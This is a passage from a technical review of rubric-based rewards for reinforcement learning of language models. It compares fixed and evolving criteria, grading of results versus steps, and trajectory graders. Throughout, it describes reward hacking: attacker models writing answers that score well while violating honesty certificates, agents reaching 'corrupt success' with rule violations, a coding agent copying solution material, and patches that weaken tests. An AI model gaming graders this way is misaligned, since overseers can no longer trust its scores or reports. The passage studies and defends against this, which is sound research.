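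Experts would then compare answers from different stages of training without knowing which stage each came from. They should not see the rubric or be told to prefer short answers, and some pairs should match in length. If quality under the strong grader levelled off and held through the longest runs, that would be good evidence that better grading can end the exploitation of grading errors. If quality still fell, but later, better grading would only have delayed the problem. If quality fell with the usual rubric but not with the penalties, whichever grader was used, that would show that the problem came from what the rubric left out.

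## Whether criteria can be fixed before training begins

In the late-order example, the manager thought of penalising false promises only after seeing one in attempt D. Supporters of fixed criteria would have her look for such replies and repair the rubric before training, then freeze it so that anyone can read the standard that shaped the agent. Supporters of evolving criteria would keep adding or rewriting criteria during training, because they expect the policy to find gaps that nobody foresaw, as happened in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

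### The finite-criteria theorem

The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a theorem from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) as proof that a fixed list of criteria has a limit that careful writing cannot remove. *CARMO* is about writing new criteria for each request.

Consider all pairs of a request and a response, with some probability distribution over them. Take any finite list of criteria, c₁ to cₙ, each of which gives every pair a number. The theorem states that some "true reward" R exists, varying from pair to pair, for which

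covariance of R with (α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β) = 0

whatever weights α and constant β the developer chooses. The best weighted sum then predicts R no better than guessing R's average every time.

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space where zero covariance means a right angle. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If the space has more than n dimensions, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and R can lie along it. The argument requires scores with finite variance and more distinct pairs than the criteria can account for, a condition that open-ended text easily meets.

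A small case shows what such a reward can look like. Suppose four kinds of reply to the late order are equally common.

| Acknowledges the delay | Offers a remedy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The average reward is 0.5 with or without an acknowledgement, and 0.5 with or without a remedy, so no weighting of the two criteria predicts the reward. A customer with these tastes would be very odd, since she would like a reply that does neither as much as one that does both. The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that it resembles anything people want. Gupta and colleagues present their results as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and say the results do not refute the performance of such methods in real settings. Chen and colleagues go further and write that a fixed rubric's chance of staying aligned approaches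 zero as tasks become more diverse, but the proof contains no such probability.

The theorem also covers only weighted sums. In the example, a rule based on the combination of both verdicts would recover the reward exactly. But no rule can separate two replies with the same pattern of verdicts, such as attempts B and D under the manager's original rubric, and three yes-or-no criteria allow only eight patterns.

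The theorem does little to settle whether criteria can be fixed before training, because it concerns one list applied to every request. Gupta and colleagues propose having a model write criteria for each request, but a developer could generate those criteria in advance and then freeze them. They only conjecture informally that adaptive criteria escape the problem. The theorem also applies to an evolving rubric that uses a finite number of criteria over the whole of training, so new criteria help only if something steers them towards what people want.

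Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a result that bears more directly on training. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. Then

error in the training update ≤ policy's sensitivity × total weight of the omitted criteria

where the sensitivity measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. If the manager's rubric omits courtesy (weight 2) and false promises (weight 5), the omitted weight is 7. Adding a correct criterion on false promises lowers it to 2. This lowers the maximum possible error, though the actual error may already have been much smaller. The formula gives the same answer whether she adds the criterion before training or halfway through.

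### Attacks on machine-written rubrics

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a strong model can exploit a rubric that another model wrote. Their 169 main tasks require conclusions that the supplied evidence cannot support. Each task has a closed set of documents, an honest answer prepared in advance, and a certificate listing what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

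One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents describe a review that found no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer explains that the percentage cannot be calculated. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, even though a lack of trials does not prove a lack of effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

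The test has four steps.

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, with no hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and the honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

An attack succeeds if it scores at least as high as the honest answer and violates the certificate. On 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, 10% to 11% of those by three versions of GPT-5.6, and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, which the researchers selected because attacks had beaten at least two of three reference models, success rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on these harder tasks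 from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, so a missing instruction explains only part of the problem.

These rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues varied only that model, using the same 45 rubrics and attacks each time. Opus 5 counted 33.3% of the attacks as successful, Gemini 3.8 Flash 66.7% and GPT-5.6-sol 75.6%. The other two models' counts both included all 15 attacks that Opus 5 counted.

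The study gives some support to fixed criteria. Rubrics based on the certificates withstood every attack on the 45 hard tasks. The final check used the same certificates, which partly guaranteed this result, but it still shows that a fixed rubric can hold when its writer knows where the trap is. Whether a rubric held also depended partly on chance. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, some failed and some held on 27 of the 45 tasks, so a developer could write several and keep one that survives attack.

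The study involved no training. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually receives only the scores and has to find gaps by trial and error.

### Repairing a rubric in advance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use similar attacks to improve a rubric before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

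1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but contains a deliberate defect.
2. A grader confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repairer revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader confirms that the response now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the revision has not damaged the other valid criteria.

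In the late-order example, the attacker might write attempt D, which makes a false promise, and the repairer would add the missing criterion before the policy had produced any replies.

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers. Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when its attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when the attacker wrote a response with no deliberate defect. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric therefore worked less well than having it build a bad answer that passes. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

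The gains in training were less even. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small policies on 2,000 user requests and measured their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For the smallest policy, the win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with directly written rubrics and 24.3% with repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the same three figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. They describe these results as indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. More direct evidence would come from tracking the policy with an independent grader until quality began to fall. The method also used the same language model as attacker, repairer and judge of defects, so a fault that the model fails to detect would survive every round.

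Finding the missing criterion may not be enough if other criteria can outweigh it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* marks some criteria as essential and gives a reward of 0 to any response that fails one of these or only partly satisfies two or more of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria into dimensions and gives credit for a dimension only if all its criteria hold. Each dimension also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels its credit whatever else the response contains. The manager could write a dimension for explaining the delay, require an acknowledgement and the true cause, and cancel the credit if the response promises anything the shop cannot guarantee. Credits from different dimensions still add up, so attempt D would lose this credit but keep the credit for its remedy.

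The robust-rewards method also hides the correct value from the model grader when the grader copies a value from the response and a program checks it. The researchers tested the grader on deliberately bad responses, some with no final answer and others written to fool it.

| Grader | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial response |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% |
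| Correct value visible to the model | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed near 95% in all three cases, so a test on ordinary responses alone would not have shown the difference. Across 15 image-based benchmarks, policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than policies trained only on whether the final answer was right. Most of those questions have known answers, so the evidence is more about errors in applying criteria than about criteria missing from the list.

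### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the wording of the rubric fixed but vary which criteria count. In their earlier runs, quality had fallen while the training score rose. In Rubric Dropout, a program removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. The program scores all attempts at a task on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. If the manager's rubric had four criteria, a stock apology would earn credit only on the steps that included the criterion on acknowledging the delay.

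The method weakens the signal for attempts that lead on one criterion only. If each criterion drops out with probability f, every attempt's average lead over the group shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f, which GRPO's division cancels. The lead also varies at random from step to step:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

When f is 0.5, an attempt that leads by 6 points on one criterion keeps an average lead of 3, with a standard deviation of 3. An attempt that leads by 1 point on each of six criteria has the same average lead but a standard deviation of 1.2, so broad improvement gives a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues treat this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established explanation of their results.

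One experiment compared the earlier 8-billion-parameter runs with runs that used dropout, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent grader. The averages cover steps 400 to 600, after quality had peaked.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Peak scores with and without dropout were similar in medicine and slightly higher with dropout in science, so most of the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak. In science, removing half the criteria reduced that decline from 21.5 points to 16.4. In medicine, removing 60% gave a slightly lower score than removing none. Each condition had one run, and the best share to remove varied with policy size and subject.

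Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the method removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. Neither version can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### Adding criteria while the policy trains

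In OnlineRubrics, Rezaei and colleagues start with a rubric written by people and add to it during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison policy each write eight answers to a prompt. A language model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The grader scores that step's answers against both these and the human-written criteria.

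In one example, the only criterion for a question about testing for carbon dioxide is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing the answers reveals this difference, which someone writing criteria from the question alone might not foresee.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways. The first column of results in the table uses only human-written criteria, on prompts left out of training.

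| Training rubric | Human-written criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubric plus criteria drawn from the starting model's answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human rubric plus comparisons with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
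| Human rubric plus comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The evolving rubrics did better than the fixed one throughout, but length accounts for much of the largest gain. Their advantage on AlpacaEval falls from 7.6–8.6 points to 2.4–3.5 points after adjustment for length.

The extra criteria in the middle row came from a fixed model, so a developer could write them before training. They produced almost all the improvement on human-written criteria. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, criteria drawn from comparisons with the current policy did clearly better. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from having more criteria and some from comparing answers, but the experiment does not show whether the comparisons had to continue throughout training.

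*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving criteria to an agent that searches the web and cites sources for its claims. Chen and colleagues describe the method as continually writing positive criteria for knowledge the agent has newly found and negative criteria for new forms of reward hacking. It then filters the criteria by how much their verdicts vary, which keeps the list from growing without limit. In the late-order case, if an agent discovered from the courier's log that a depot had flooded, a positive criterion would reward replies that give this cause. If later replies began to recite the shop's entire refund policy, a negative criterion would penalise that.

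### Training the grader as well

Some developers train the model that writes the criteria. Xu and colleagues trained Rubric-ARM, a paired rubric writer and judge, on recorded preferences, keeping one of the two fixed while the other learned. This improves the criteria but doesn't necessarily adapt them to a particular policy. In the RubricArmor comparison, Rubric-ARM averaged 68.5%, slightly below the 70.1% for rubrics written directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general model. It did better than those rubrics on chat and much worse on safety, which may reflect its training preferences.

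*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University and Tencent in which the rubric writer adapts to the policy during training. The writer reads a group of the policy's latest answers and produces yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, meant to tell those answers apart. A separate, fixed grader applies the criteria. Training alternates between the writer and the policy.

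Part of the writer's reward measures how well its criteria separate the answers. A criterion scores p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that satisfy it, and this part of the reward is the weighted average of those scores. A criterion scores 0.25 if half the answers pass and 0 if all pass or all fail. This encourages the writer to drop criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, but it doesn't require a criterion to measure quality. If every reply to the late order gives the true cause and half use the customer's first name, the criterion on the cause scores 0 and one on first names scores 0.25.

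The other part of the reward comes from anchor data, in which each prompt has seven answers ranked from best to worst. The writer writes its criteria without seeing these answers. The grader then scores the answers using the criteria, and the writer gets a higher reward if better-ranked answers score higher.

Policies trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% for policies trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger model. In a second round, an updated rubric writer improved the policy more than the old one did on all four tests of writing and general requests. Tencent now uses a model trained by this method for AI answers in WeChat Search, where it increased search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour relative to the previous production model. That trial did not compare it with a model trained on a fixed rubric.

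### What ties a moving standard to human intent

All three of these systems keep something fixed.

| System | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Extra criteria for each prompt | The human-written rubric |
| Rubric-ARM | The rubric writer and the judge | Recorded preferences |
| DynamicRubric | The rubric writer and its criteria | Ranked answers and the grader |

The disagreement is therefore partly about what should stay fixed during training. A ranking can express a preference that nobody has put into words, but if the ranked answers come from older models, they may include no example of a trick that the policy has just learned. Tencent updates its anchors to keep the feedback reliable, so someone must decide which new answers count as good.

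OnlineRubrics offers some reassurance, since its policies improved even on human-written criteria alone. The evidence from DynamicRubric is harder to interpret. Removing the anchors lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separating answers lowered it to 52.7%. A language model may already distinguish fairly well which differences matter, at least over a short period of training, but a slow drift would take many more rounds to show.

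One result suggests that adapting a rubric to the policy during training can backfire. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which shifts weight during training towards the criteria whose verdicts vary most. Late in training, it scored 27.0% on the medical test, compared with 28.2% for unchanged weights, and the training grader gave more undeserved credit. They suggest that POW3R increased the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. DynamicRubric also favours criteria with varied verdicts, so its anchors may matter more in a long training run than in the short test.

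Answers can also vary too little on a criterion. If every current answer shares a fault, comparing those answers with one another will not reveal it. Comparing them with the starting model's answers could, which is an advantage of the version of OnlineRubrics that does this. Even then, GRPO would get no signal from the new criterion until at least one attempt avoided the fault.

Self-critique takes the idea furthest. Chen and colleagues describe systems in which one model writes both the answers and the criteria, and they suggest that such loops could eventually need no outside supervision. But without an outside standard, there is no way to tell whether a set of criteria is better or just easier to meet. One system they describe, RLCER, keeps only criteria that correlate with correct answers. This is a sound check for mathematics, but it can't be used for replies to a complaint, which have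 no answer key.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent would weaken its own evaluation, but gives only a partial proof. If the conjecture is right, evolving criteria would give such an agent a way to do this, because its answers help determine the criteria.

Evolving criteria are also harder to inspect. OnlineRubrics trained on 1,500 everyday prompts for three passes and added about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, or roughly 36,000 in total. People had written 15,528 for the same prompts. The new criteria are as readable as the old ones, but each affects the policy as soon as a model writes it. A developer could review only a sample of them, usually after they had already affected training.

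### Comparing scores over time

When the criteria change, the same reply can receive a different score. Suppose a reply scores 1.0 early in training, when the criteria require the true cause of a problem and a permitted remedy. Later, when every reply meets those criteria, new ones for brevity and warmth replace them, and the same reply might score 0.4. GRPO can still use these scores, because it only compares replies graded together. But the average score can fall without the policy getting worse, or stay steady while the policy improves.

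Developers can get around this by grading every saved version of the policy against a standard that plays no part in training, as Rezaei and colleagues did with their held-out human rubrics. A developer could also save answers from each stage and regrade them whenever the criteria change. If the new criteria rank the earlier answers in a very different order, a person should find out why before training continues.

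### Fixed and evolving rubrics at equal cost

None of these studies compares a carefully repaired fixed rubric with an evolving one. DynamicRubric outperformed fixed rubrics written by a model that had seen only the prompts. RubricArmor was tested against other ways of writing rubrics in advance and against trained rubric writers, but not against a rubric that changed during training. Language models judged the main comparisons, and the methods used different amounts of computation. OnlineRubrics needs a second set of answers and eight comparisons for each prompt at every step, while RubricArmor runs its attacks only once.

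A fair experiment would give several copies of one policy the same prompts and the same grader, starting from the same human rubric:

- **Frozen:** the rubric never changes.
- **Repaired:** the developer spends the extra budget on attacks and repairs before training, then freezes the rubric.
- **Evolving:** the developer spends the same budget on new criteria during training.
- **Replayed:** a fresh copy of the policy trains from the start on all the criteria that the evolving run produced, with no further changes.

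The replayed copy takes more resources because it needs the evolving run first, but it separates the effect of the new criteria's content from the effect of their timing. Each condition would need several long runs and blind comparisons by experts, as in the experiment proposed earlier for testing stronger graders.

If the repaired rubric did as well as the evolving one, developers would have little reason to give up a standard that people can read in advance. If only the replayed rubric did as well, developers could let the criteria evolve in a trial run, have people review the results and freeze them for the real run. If the policy trained with the replayed rubric found new gaps that the evolving run had closed as they appeared, that would be strong evidence that criteria have to change along with the policy.

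## Whether to grade the result, the steps or both

Most of the criteria described so far apply to finished work, such as a reply, a patch or a set of records. But an agent may take hundreds of steps before it finishes anything, and some of those steps help while others waste time or do harm. A developer therefore has to choose which parts of an attempt to grade, as well as the criteria for grading them.

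### Credit assignment

Working out which actions deserve the reward is known as credit assignment. Standard GRPO does not do this, because it gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. When the database check rewarded attempt A at the late-order task, it therefore also reinforced the invented cause. If a rubric instead scores attempt A below the other attempts, training makes its sensible steps less likely too, such as looking up the order first.

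Some of these errors cancel out over many attempts. If good and bad attempts both begin with the lookup, its rewards and punishments roughly balance. But in longer attempts, training has to separate the effects of more steps. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

Long tasks also produce more groups in which every attempt receives the same score, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

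p^G + (1 − p)^G

Suppose a task takes 300 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The agent will succeed in about 5% of attempts, and 67% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes.

### The case for grading only the result

Grading the result leaves the agent free to find its own method. A criterion for the steps, such as "reads the shipping record before replying", would lower the score of an agent that found the true cause in an email from the courier. The agent could also exploit this criterion by opening the record every time and ignoring it.

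Developers can sometimes get results to grade more often by dividing a long task into stages. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build on their own earlier code, gives each stage its own checks. Most of them also retest earlier behaviour, so an agent generally can't pass a stage while breaking what it built before.

### Agentic Rubrics

Result grading can also cover more than tests do. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, describe a method in which an agent studies the code before writing the criteria. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

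1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives a bug report and has up to 30 turns to explore the repository. It cannot see the hidden tests or the original fix.
2. It writes a rubric with four groups of criteria, and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The groups cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch meets the bug report's requirements, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether it should behave correctly when run.
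3. GPT-5 reads the bug report, the rubric and a proposed patch, and marks each criterion as met or unmet without running any code.
4. A program computes the weighted share of criteria met.

GPT-5 does not see how the agent produced the patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a grader.

The researchers tested the method by using it to choose among patches. Two Qwen models each made 16 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each method picked one patch per task, and the researchers ran the benchmark's own tests to check whether it was correct.

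| Way of choosing the patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Agentic Rubrics closed about 60% of the gap between choosing patches at random and choosing perfectly. They also did better than tests written by the same model, which have to run properly and distinguish good patches from bad ones.

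The rubric scores agreed well with the benchmark's tests. A randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.886). The human-written fixes averaged above 0.8, but some lost marks because they made the edit somewhere other than where the rubric specified.

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections to these patches substantive, most often because the patch missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. The other 46% included objections that were redundant or required one particular solution. GPT-5 also graded the patches, so the 54% needs confirmation from human reviewers, though it is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests.

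### Conduct that the result can hide

An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then read the full transcripts to check, for example, whether the agent's statements matched the records and whether the agent had done what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. When those successes were excluded, no model succeeded on all four attempts at more than 24% of tasks. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 was also one of the models tested and a manual review found faults in the benchmark.

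A grader with the final message and the shipping records could detect the cause invented in attempt A. Other misconduct is visible only in the trajectory. For example, if the agent improperly opened another customer's file, neither the reply nor the order database would show it.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports that a coding agent retrieved existing solution material in 4.3% of its training attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so a reward based only on tests would tend to favour copying. The team added a judge to filter out badly specified tasks and a monitor that checks trajectories for such behaviour. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures do not separate the monitor's effect from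 the filter's.

### Graders that read the whole trajectory

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a trajectory grader on records of people working with a coding agent. They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared it had finished. They measured success by code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. This measure was available for only 4% of segments.

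To make use of the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 label every segment with 24 features, which they call Critic Rubrics. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission. Nine describe the user's reaction, and two describe technical failures. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict both the features and code survival.

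The researchers used this critic to choose among eight attempts on 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Random choice succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained on code survival alone and 73.8% for one also trained on the features. Accepting the first attempt that scored above a threshold improved on random choice by slightly more, 17.7 points, and needed only 1.35 attempts on average.

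The training data mattered a lot. A critic trained only on benchmark attempts chose correctly 45.6% of the time, worse than random, and could not predict code survival in real use. Another critic, trained on real use and the features but asked to predict the exact share of surviving code, also chose correctly 45.6% of the time.

The evidence that the critic helps with training is weak. Fine-tuning a model on the segments the critic ranked highest raised the number of solved tasks from 233 to 239 out of 500, an increase that could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on segments whose code had survived completely raised it to 252.

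Choosing one good attempt is also easier than rewarding every attempt, because a selector only has to rank a good attempt first, while GRPO uses every attempt's score. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two trajectory graders that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, the first produced steady improvement, but the second eventually made training collapse. The second was worse at separating passing attempts from failing ones across the whole range, and its scores were less reliable estimates of success. The 54.2% and 40.6% results for Agentic Rubrics therefore do not show how well the method would work as a reward.

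### Expert criteria for one step

A developer can also grade a single important step. An agent that searches documents often starts by rewriting the user's question as a search query, and a poor query can spoil everything that follows. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investment company Vanguard turned expert judgement into a reward for this step.

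Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: preserving the question's meaning (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), adding distinguishing terms (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A model grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combines these weighted scores with a program's score for how highly the search ranked passages containing the answer.

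| Reward for the query | Answer in the top three passages | Groups with differing scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The graded search score gave GRPO a learning signal in six times as many groups as the hit-or-miss reward, but the resulting policy did no better than using the original question unchanged. The rubric added few usable groups, yet it produced all of the improvement over the original question. In this experiment, a denser signal was not enough without criteria that steered the policy in a useful direction.

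Two model graders without access to the rubric also gave the final answers slightly higher marks, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to get high marks from its training grader. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it is not direct evidence about finance.

### Scores for every step

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores every action of a question-answering agent. In one of its questions, the agent must give the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. An agent that guesses 1755 gets the same result as one that looks up the university and then its founding year. Chen and colleagues cite this kind of lucky success as the reason for grading steps.

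ARCO's rubric model writes three criteria for each action, scores the action on each from −1 to 1, and averages the scores. After a first stage of learning from examples written by GPT-5.4, it trains alongside the policy by reducing

(sum of the step scores − final result)²

where the final result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to label individual steps during this stage, but the formula does not determine how to divide the credit. For a successful attempt with three steps, scores of 1, 0 and 0 fit as well as 0, 0 and 1. The model has to learn a sensible division from its early examples and from many attempts.

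The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on three sets of 500 questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 47.8 | 19.4 |
| Correct answer only (better of two methods) | 41.0 | 63.4 | 26.0 |
| Rubric for the whole attempt (best of three methods) | 38.0 | 61.4 | 26.6 |
| Step scores without written criteria | 38.6 | 62.0 | 25.8 |
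| ARCO | 42.8 | 65.2 | 27.4 |

Rewarding only the correct answer beat grading the whole attempt with rubrics on two of the three sets, and on all three with a Llama model as the policy. This supports grading only the result when a program can check it. ARCO came first in all six comparisons, but its lead over the next-best method was 4 to 14 questions out of 500.

ARCO's criteria were also fairly general. A model that saw a rubric and four actions from the same attempt identified the right action between 42% and 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. ARCO still needs a known final result, which tasks like the late order do not have.

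### Dividing up a rubric score

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, assign credit to steps without a known result. A grader writes criteria after reading all the attempts in a group, judges each finished attempt, and cites the steps responsible for each verdict. A step's quality, Q, is the share of the criteria citing it that the attempt passed. For steps of equal length,

step's advantage = attempt's advantage × (number of steps × w) ÷ (sum of w over all steps)

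where w is Q if the attempt's advantage is positive and 1 − Q if it is negative. Good steps therefore receive most of the credit for an above-average attempt, and poor steps receive most of the blame for a below-average one.

Suppose attempt A has an advantage of −1 and the grader applies the manager's three criteria. (DRACO drops any criterion that every attempt passes, so assume that some attempt in the group failed each one.)

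| Step in attempt A | Verdicts citing the step | Q | Standard GRPO | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | None | 0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| Issues the refund | One pass | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Writes the message | One pass, one failure | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |

The message now gets most of the penalty, and the refund gets none. But the lookup is still penalized, because no criterion mentions it and so it gets the average Q of the other steps. The true statement that the parcel was late is penalized along with the invented cause, because both are in the same message.

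Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in nine simulated apps.

| Training reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| Unit tests | 80.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% |
| Rubrics written for each task | 82.1% |
| Rubrics written for each task, with step credit | 85.3% |

Step credit added 3.2 points when the criteria were specific to the task and 0.8 when they were general, perhaps because general criteria seldom point to particular steps. On a harder set of tasks, all five trained policies scored between 59.3% and 61.5%. Each result comes from one training run, and even random rewards raised the score on the main set to 74.0%. The researchers acknowledge that better final scores do not prove the credit went to the right steps.

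*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another method, which mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, because comparisons between steps are more detailed but noisier. It sets the mixture for each decision according to the probability the model assigned to its own output.

### Combining tests with rubrics

When a task has both tests and a rubric, the simplest reward is a weighted sum. With equal weights, code that fails the tests but has a perfect rubric score gets 0.5, the same as code that passes with a rubric score of zero. The developer can avoid this tie by making the tests a precondition, so that failing code always gets 0, or by giving the tests more than half the weight.

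| Tests | Rubric score | Equal weights | 0.6 for tests, 0.4 for rubric | Equal weights, with tests as a precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pass | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fail | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |

The precondition also gives both failures the same reward. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing, even if one attempt was nearly right. Good work also gets 0 if a faulty test rejects it.

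The weighted sum still gives a signal in such groups, but that signal comes only from the rubric. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a rubric weight of 0.01 would produce the same advantages as a weight of 0.4. The policy could then learn to write failing code that scores well on the rubric. In Agentic Rubrics, for example, failing patches often scored well on the criteria against cheating, which even a patch that changed almost nothing could meet. Without this division, a small weight would have a small effect.

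If every attempt passes, both rules let the rubric distinguish between them, which tests alone cannot do.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) sets out similar options for code that must be both correct and fast. A weighted sum can give incorrect code credit for speed, which other rules prevent. In stages where the task is to make code faster, *Multi-step SWE* gives a reward of 1 only if the output is correct and the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution.

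Adding a model's judgement to tests can improve training. Shum and colleagues report that training with both tests and their trajectory grader raised the policy's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points over training with tests alone. That benchmark scores only test results, so it would not measure any improvement in readability.

### SWE Atlas

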